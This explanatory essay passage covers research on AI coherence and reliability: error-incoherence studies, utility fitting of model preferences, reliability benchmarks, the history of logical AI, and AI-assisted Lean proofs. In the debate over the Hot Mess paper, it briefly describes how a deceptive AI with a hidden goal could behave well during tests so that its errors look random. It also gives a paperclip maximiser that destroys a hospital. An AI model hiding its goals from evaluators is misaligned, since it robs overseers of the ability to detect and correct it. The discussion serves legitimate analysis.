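Even if the rankings are right, a less coherent agent can be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein estimates an agent's effectiveness as its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent that coherently applies 80% of its 10 units of ability has an effectiveness of 8, while one that coherently applies 30% of its 100 units has an effectiveness of 30.

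### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein and others then looked for a measure that did not depend on people's impressions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

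$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four imaginary models each answer it four times:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
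| C | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| D | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two models can have the same total error even if one always makes the same mistake and the other makes a different one each time. Hägele and colleagues compare the repeated mistake to an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, and the varying mistakes to an industrial accident. In their summary, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

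They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they applied the same split to the probabilities a model gave each option.

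Hägele and colleagues' clearest finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Difficulty may be part of the reason, since models reason for longer about harder questions. One reader objected that the result was obvious, because everyone makes more random mistakes on complicated tasks. But difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

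Telling a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that models with a larger reasoning budget backtrack more and correct more of their mistakes.

Averaging several answers also helps. If model B's answers were independent, averaging four at a time would cut its variance from 16 to 4, but averaging would not help model A. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

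The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger ones made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

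### The dispute over error-incoherence

*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a 2026 essay, objects that the measure ignores the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is rarely wrong, yet its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1. Model D in the table, a milder case, has the smallest error of the four models and the highest possible score. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0. A superhuman AI could therefore count as more incoherent than a person.

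Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the paper, agreed about the broken model. He replied that the measure describes what failures look like when they happen, and that developers are already working hard to make failures rarer. He would rather have the model with tiny bias, because any goal it pursued by mistake would probably differ between runs and change over time. An AI that deceived people to pursue a hidden goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its errors would show up as bias.

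This assumes that the model pursues its hidden goal while someone is measuring it. According to the essay, a deceptive AI could behave well during tests, and its few visible errors might then be random. The measure also compares separate runs, so it cannot show whether a model sticks to one mistaken goal within a single run. One of the paper's authors accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise one. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

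The measure may also combine failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it needed to know, or consider everything relevant and weigh it badly. Repeating the instruction just before the agent acts would help only with the first. Variation can even be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs at random, which would be scored as error on a test where the correct move is always the same.

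The essay argues that as models got larger, their errors mostly became more coherent or showed no change in coherence. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, because two of the three main comparisons linked greater intelligence with more incoherence. But those two were his own survey and the artificial task with small models. Neither is strong evidence about large language models, so the mixed Qwen3 and Gemma results deserve more weight. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

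### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences instead of errors and found a much clearer trend. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models could answer only "A" or "B". Each pair was presented several times, with the order swapped, so a model that always answered "A" would appear to have no preference.

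They then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. People and models don't always choose the same way twice, so the function gives each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

- $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the average utilities of the two outcomes.
- $v_x$ and $v_y$ are their variances, which measure how much those utilities vary.
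- $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, using the normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

If a parrot has an average utility of 1, a kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of utilities and variances predicts the model's choices well, its preferences are inconsistent.

The fit improved steadily with scale, and larger models also had fewer circular preferences like the taxi passenger's. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce circles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

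Mazeika and colleagues also tested more than transitivity. Expected utility theory implies that a 50% chance of $100 should be worth half the utility of $100 plus half the utility of nothing, and larger models came closer to this. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences affect more than the answers to A-or-B questions, but they leave many choices unexplained.

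### How stable the preferences are

*Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that the forced-choice method, which makes a model choose between two options, can produce answers that depend heavily on how the question is framed. The order of the options can matter too. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always chose whichever option came first. The larger Llama 3.3 70B did so less, and GPT-4o hardly at all. Some of the apparent growth in consistency might therefore come from larger models being less sensitive to option order.

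Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They gave 20 models pairs of Quora questions, along with some artificial ones, and had each model answer the question it picked. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the models most affected by the order of the questions. On a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

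Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models in the analysis, because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit a model, since a person who controls the order of the offers could take advantage of a model that always picks the first. But including all the models makes the trend weaker evidence that capable models develop settled values.

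A harder test changes the options slightly. If a model would rather see a town get a clinic than a stadium, it should also prefer a better-equipped clinic to the stadium. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. To pass, a model had to choose each version at least as often as any worse version against the same alternative.

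Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. The results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4 show no steady rise with size:

| GPT-5.4 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting models in this family reason first improved their results so much that the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

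When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average, but they didn't apply that ranking consistently when they compared the versions with something else. The test is very strict, though, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even the set-up with the lowest pass rate, 10.1%, followed a rising curve very closely overall. Ajayi and colleagues therefore show that models' preferences are inconsistent in the details, but not that they are arbitrary.

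Other tests have had similar results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports almost perfect transitivity in choices between investments, with scores from 0.957 to 1.000. But the models broke another rule, that adding a third option should not change how the first two compare. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $4 for a pen, they should pay $6 to swap the pen for the mug. The models' answers broke this rule too often for any single utility function to summarise them faithfully.

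Consistent answers may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the models' choices between pairs left out of the fitting. But Wang and colleagues report that trying to use those preferences to make the models work harder had no reliable effect.

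### Getting easy questions right every time

People who use an AI model often care more about whether it will get the next question right than about its preferences. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. The team gave each question six times to 18 models, including several released in autumn 2026.

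The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. On this measure the same five models averaged only 86%:

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
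| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Much of the drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong (roughly, bias), and the other half from questions it sometimes got right (roughly, variance).

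The scores make models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would answer correctly 16 times.

Stronger models were generally more reliable, but Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, by 85.8% to 80.5%. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's 16-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

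Most of the mistakes had little to do with logic, and about 73% came from misreading an image. In the first, larger pool of questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. About 8% of the errors came from answering a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, a model might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though someone had changed the detail that made the solution work.

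Longer tasks leave more room for variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that AI agents chose similar kinds of action each time they attempted a task, but often took them in a different order. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

### Reliability and coherence

Reliability, or getting the right result every time, is different from having coherent beliefs and preferences. Someone who pays for the same circular taxi trip every day is perfectly predictable but has incoherent preferences. A chess player who wants only to win may have coherent preferences and still blunder in every third game.

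*Humanity's First Exam* and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measure reliability. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures how much of a model's unreliability is random, which requires knowing the right answers but not the model's preferences. *Utility Engineering*, *AI Revealed Preferences* and *Incoherent Values?* measure coherence, mostly by testing transitivity, which is only one of the four axioms. Sohl-Dickstein asked survey respondents about a mixture of coherence and self-sabotage.

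A model's preferences can therefore become less circular while a growing share of its remaining mistakes is random. The argument that inconsistent agents lose money is about coherence, so only the preference studies test its prediction. They support it for simple choices between fixed options, but in the GPT-5.4 family, coherence no longer increases with model size once the options change slightly.

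Yudkowsky's weaker claim was that people will not be able to foresee a highly optimised agent's large incoherences. The preference studies do not test this directly, but people can still foresee some of the models' ordinary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models answered one spatial reasoning question incorrectly, although they rarely failed the other three questions in the same group.

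## Whether an AI needs logic built into it

The language models in these tests have no built-in rules of logic. For decades, many leading AI researchers expected a generally intelligent machine to need them, because they thought of intelligence as drawing conclusions from stored facts.

### A program that deduces what to do

The American computer scientist John McCarthy set out this idea at a conference in 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a logical language. A person could improve its behaviour by telling it something new, without rewriting the program. The advice taker would deduce further sentences from the ones it had and carry out any command it deduced.

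In the main example, someone sitting at a desk at home needs to get to the airport. Slightly simplified, the program starts with these premises:

1. I am at my desk, and I want to be at the airport.
2. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county.
3. Home is walkable, and the county is drivable.
4. If a place is walkable, I can walk from where I am in it to anywhere else in it.
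5. If a place is drivable and I am at my car, I can drive to anywhere in it.
6. If a series of actions I can take leads to something I want, I should do the first one.

The fourth premise looks like this in symbols:

$$\text{walkable}(x) \land \text{at}(y,x) \land \text{at}(z,x) \land \text{at}(I,y) \rightarrow \text{can}(\text{go}(y,z,\text{walking}))$$

If $x$ is home, $y$ is the desk and $z$ is the car, the program deduces that it can walk to the car. It then deduces that, once at the car, it could drive to the airport, and finally that it should walk to the car.

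McCarthy held that a program would have common sense if it deduced a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew, so it did not need logical omniscience. This is close to Cherniak's later standard for having beliefs. But the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the conference that McCarthy's conclusion about how to get to the airport did not seriously follow from the premises. It might be cheaper to call a taxi, or the traveller might decide to cancel the flight. Most rules about getting to an airport have exceptions like these, and deduction needs rules that have none.

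Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a more general claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), where they proposed that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Symbols here are physical patterns, such as charges in a computer's memory, that combine into larger expressions. A physical symbol system holds these expressions and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy them. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

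"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence is a symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be generally intelligent. Newell and Simon offered this as a hypothesis that experiments could overturn. It requires less logic than McCarthy's proposal, since the processes don't have to be valid deductions. A chess program that tries out moves using rules of thumb, for example, is a symbol system.

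### The frame problem and McDermott's retraction

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty they called the frame problem. To prove that a person could phone someone by looking up the number and dialling it, they had to add a rule that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $m$ actions and $n$ facts, a program might need $m \times n$ rules of this kind. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts to track could need 100,000 rules, nearly all of them needed just to specify that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

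The obvious remedy is a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which it can. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found that these logics could fail on a simple example. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at Fred. We expect Fred to die, which breaks the default that living people stay alive. But the gun might have become unloaded during the wait, which breaks the default that loaded guns stay loaded, and then Fred survives. Each version contains one exception, so minimising exceptions does not rule out either of them.

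Logicians later found ways round this, for example by listing, for each fact, every action that can change it. The broader problem of how a machine could tell what is relevant remained. In 1984 Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot blows up while listing the consequences it can safely ignore.

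McDermott gave up on the programme in 1987, in *A Critique of Pure Reason*. He had supported it along with McCarthy, Hayes and several others, as Reichgelt (1987) pointed out in a review. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, joked about disillusioned logicists who turn against logic altogether, but thought McDermott too reasonable to be one.

The plan had been to write down everyday knowledge in logic first and decide later how programs would use it. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if most thinking is deduction, and that very little of it is. For example, a mechanic who finds that a car won't start and its lights are dim will suspect a flat battery. That is the best explanation, but a corroded cable would produce the same signs. Adding the premise "if a car won't start and its lights are dim, the battery is flat" would make the inference deductive, but this premise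 is false, and a list of its exceptions would never end.

Doyle largely agreed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) that logic is not the proper theory of thinking, as Harman had also argued. McCarthy kept working on logical AI. He called Hayes's plan for formalising everyday physics "on the wrong track" in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), but he blamed Hayes's cumbersome way of describing objects.

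McDermott gives a good argument that deduction alone isn't enough for a machine, but he doesn't show that a machine could manage without any. The mechanic still has to deduce that a car with a flat battery should start with jump leads.

### Whether thoughts need structured symbols

By the 1980s some researchers had turned to neural networks, in which many simple units pass numbers to each other through adjustable connections. Supporters of this approach, called connectionists, hoped to explain thinking without symbols or rules. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this could not work:

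1. Abilities to think come in groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of parts, because the same parts in a different order make the other thought.
3. A neural network does not need such parts. It could have one unit for "John loves Mary" and no way at all to represent "Mary loves John".
4. A network that does contain structured symbols is only a way of building a symbol system, much as silicon is.
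5. So networks either fail to explain thinking or add nothing to the symbolic explanation.

They said the same about inference. A person who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can also infer it from "it is cold, wet and windy", and a mind that could do one but not the other would be very strange.

The connectionist Paul Smolensky replied that numbers can carry structure without containing separate symbols. Suppose John is the pair of numbers (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1). The role of lover is also (1, 0), and the role of loved one is (0, 1). Multiplying each person by a role and adding the results gives a grid whose rows are people and whose columns are roles:

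$$\text{John loves Mary} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Mary loves John} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either grid by the lover role picks out the first column, which identifies the lover. In a realistic network, each person and role would be a long list of numbers, so no single unit would stand for John.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered that such a network could be systematic but did not have to be. The same is true of a symbol system, since a programmer could write a rule that allows "John" only in front of "loves". Both sides therefore need a further explanation of why real minds are systematic.

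A network may learn logical rules through training, although it does not always do so. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught networks commands such as "walk" and "walk twice", and then taught them "jump" on its own. The networks correctly followed only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice". In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, and it learned to combine new words about as well as people did.

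Language models are systematic in some ways and not others. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the child 33% of the time. Yet models easily reverse such a statement when it is in the prompt. Fodor and Pylyshyn were probably right that flexible thinking needs some structure, but a network can learn this structure from examples.

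### Robots without a model of the world

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected symbols more thoroughly. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that researchers had started with the wrong abilities. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and survive, and only a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert knowledge. Brooks concluded that language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once the more basic abilities exist.

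Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. None of them used a central map or plan. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its arm moved until its two fingers were on either side of a can. The hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers, so it needed no signal from the arm. Brooks said that a robot does better to use the world itself as its model, since the world is always up to date.

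Brooks's approach avoids the frame problem, because a robot that keeps looking doesn't need to deduce what has stayed the same. The philosopher David Kirsh replied that this works only for tasks where the relevant facts are in view. Someone planning next month's holiday has to think about things that no sensor can detect today. Brooks co-founded iRobot in 1990, and its Roomba vacuum cleaner is a success for his approach but is not a general intelligence. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore later drew a related contrast between machines that deduce their actions and machines that settle on whatever satisfies many weak constraints at once.

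### How language models learn to reason

Language models follow neither McCarthy nor Brooks. They are neural networks that handle plenty of symbols, but their programmers give them no rules of inference. Their first stage of training is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of $p$, its penalty is

$$-\log_2 p$$

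Suppose the text reads "Ann is at the museum or the concert. She is not at the museum, so she is at the" and the next word is "concert". A model that gives "concert" a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 1, and one that gives it 99% gets a penalty of about 0.014. Training adjusts the connections to reduce the total penalty. Text contains too many variations on this sentence for a model to memorise, so the model gets a lower penalty if it learns something that works like disjunctive syllogism. But it also lowers its penalty by learning people's common mistakes, because those are in the text too.

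The second stage, reinforcement learning, can correct some of these mistakes. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or programming exercises, and the model writes several attempts at each. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models in January 2025, each attempt $i$ gets a score based on its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

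If one attempt in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right attempt then scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token of the right attempt more likely and every token of the others less likely. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way without first showing it worked solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer answers and recheck its own steps.

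Rewarding correct final answers also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach them. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when models could make hundreds of attempts at a problem, those without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as those with it. This suggests that reinforcement learning at the time mostly made models more reliable at using what they had already learned from text.

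In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal workings of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to see what it had learned. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. Replacing the Texas pattern with the one for California changed its answer to "Sacramento", which showed that it had used the state as an intermediate step. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

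### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason had serious limits. They tested such models on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The others involved swapping coloured checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks.

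On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size, neither kind solved any. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved a tower that takes 31 moves but failed a river crossing that takes 11, perhaps because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are far more common online.

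Alex Lawsen replied in an article that listed Claude as an author. It had started partly as a joke and contained errors of its own, but it made one decisive objection. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving river crossings with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also objected that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

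The output limit cannot explain all the failures. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 that the models could write. But ten disks would need only about 10,000, and the models failed there too. Small, random slips may explain more. This is how often a model would solve the puzzle if it got each move right 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
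|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 |

Accuracy would collapse this way even if the model reasoned equally well throughout. Most people would also make a mistake in 1,023 moves, and nobody would conclude that they cannot reason. Still, a simple program that follows the rules makes no mistakes, so the experiment did find a real difference between the models of 2025 and a machine with logic built in.

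### What models have proved since

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level ones. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. *Just Now, GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (Li, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Later that month, the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, according to *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

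A high score might partly reflect similar problems in the training data, but that doesn't explain solutions to problems that nobody had solved before. In the same month, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems".

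On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number $x$ above 1 has a $1/\ln x$ chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to $n$, and the hypothesis implies that this estimate is never off by much more than $\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is a million, the estimate is about 130 too high, and $\sqrt{n}$ is 1,000.

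The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks people have misread this result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the model for months. The model also relied on Lean, a symbolic system for checking proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. Marcus expects such methods to help much less in medicine or business, where nobody can check answers as exactly.

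Marcus is right about the guidance in this case, but models don't always need it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from the proof, arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He and Marcus agree that checkable answers matter a great deal, but disagree about how much of the world's work has them.

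### What a proof checker adds

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that a small program called the kernel must approve every proof. Its check is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a lucky guess. This makes the kernel useful alongside a model that produces many ideas and sometimes makes mistakes.

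The Riemann proof shows why this matters. It has about 17 million lines of Lean and no version for human readers. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. Nobody could have checked it by reading it. Yet within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

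A checker can guarantee only the statement written in its language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's last theorem, which holds that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But the Lean version also allows zero, which makes it false, since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used a statement that experts had already vetted, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

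The kernel can also have bugs, and Aaronson notes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, so researchers built new checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem if set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that con-leche and another independently written checker both accepted the whole Riemann proof.

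This extra certainty has practical value. Because of a sign error, OpenAI had to retract three of the 722 papers in its October release. None of the three had Lean code. Aaronson wrote in November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate.

### Built-in logic and learned skill

This history counts strongly against the idea that designers must build logic into a general AI. Systems based on explicit deduction struggled with everyday tasks, while neural networks without built-in deduction became the most general AI systems so far and then proved famous theorems. Newell and Simon's hypothesis could still hold in the sense that language models process tokens on digital computers, which are physical symbol systems. But spreadsheets are physical symbol systems in the same sense, so this version of the hypothesis doesn't help anyone design an intelligent machine.

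The claim that an AI needs logic inside it is more plausible if learned deduction counts as logic. Models have learned to take intermediate steps, both internally and in the text they write before answering, and some of those steps are deductions. Models combine these deductions with estimates, memories and habits, as people do. When a result has to be certain, a separate program usually applies the strict logic, such as a proof checker or the program that marks the model's answers during training.

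The best-fitting reading of "logical reasoning" is logical skill. The leading general models are now excellent at solving logic and mathematics problems, although their choices are still inconsistent in the ways *Incoherent Values?* found. Their skill does not prove that general intelligence requires it, because they all learned from the writing of people who reason, and developers then trained them on problems that reward reasoning. GPT-4 could already translate, write code and pass professional exams when it scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so a good deal of breadth came before that skill.

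## Whether consistent reasoning leads to good goals

AI models have become excellent at logic and mathematics. If better reasoning also led to better goals, a highly capable AI would probably be benevolent. Some philosophers think anything clever enough would see that cruelty is wrong. Others think reasoning can only help an agent get what it already wants.

### A consistent paperclip-maker and an inconsistent helper

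The standard example of a consistent agent with a terrible goal is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it could either leave a hospital alone and make 10 million paperclips for certain, or melt the building down for its steel, with a 90% chance of making 12 million and a 10% chance of making none. The machine melts down the hospital because that plan makes more paperclips on average, 10.8 million.

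The paperclip machine's preferences satisfy all four axioms of expected utility. It can compare any two prospects by their average number of paperclips, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. It will take a risk that is small enough and refuse one that is large enough. Making two options part of the same gamble does not change which has the higher average. Nobody can lead the machine through a series of trades to a certain loss of paperclips.

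Suppose Nora is kind and has a free Saturday. She prefers visiting a lonely neighbour to helping at the food bank, helping at the food bank to helping a friend move house, and helping the friend to visiting the neighbour. If each change of plan costs her £5 in bus fares, after three changes she will have spent £15 and returned to her original plan. Her preferences are intransitive, but everything she considers doing is kind. Dropping one of these preferences would save her money but wouldn't make her kinder.

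The axioms cannot separate good goals from bad ones, because if an agent's preferences satisfy them, the opposite preferences do too. If the original preferences don't run in a circle, the reversed ones don't either, and the other three axioms also still hold. So if a coherent saint maximises the expected value of a utility function $U$, an equally coherent agent could maximise the expected value of $-U$, and would want the opposite of everything the saint wants. Anyone who thinks that good reasoning leads to good goals must therefore mean more by "reasoning" than obeying these axioms, or add another premise.

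### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that a shop sells umbrellas leads someone to buy one only if they want to stay dry. Hume thought this was also true of beliefs about what is good. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

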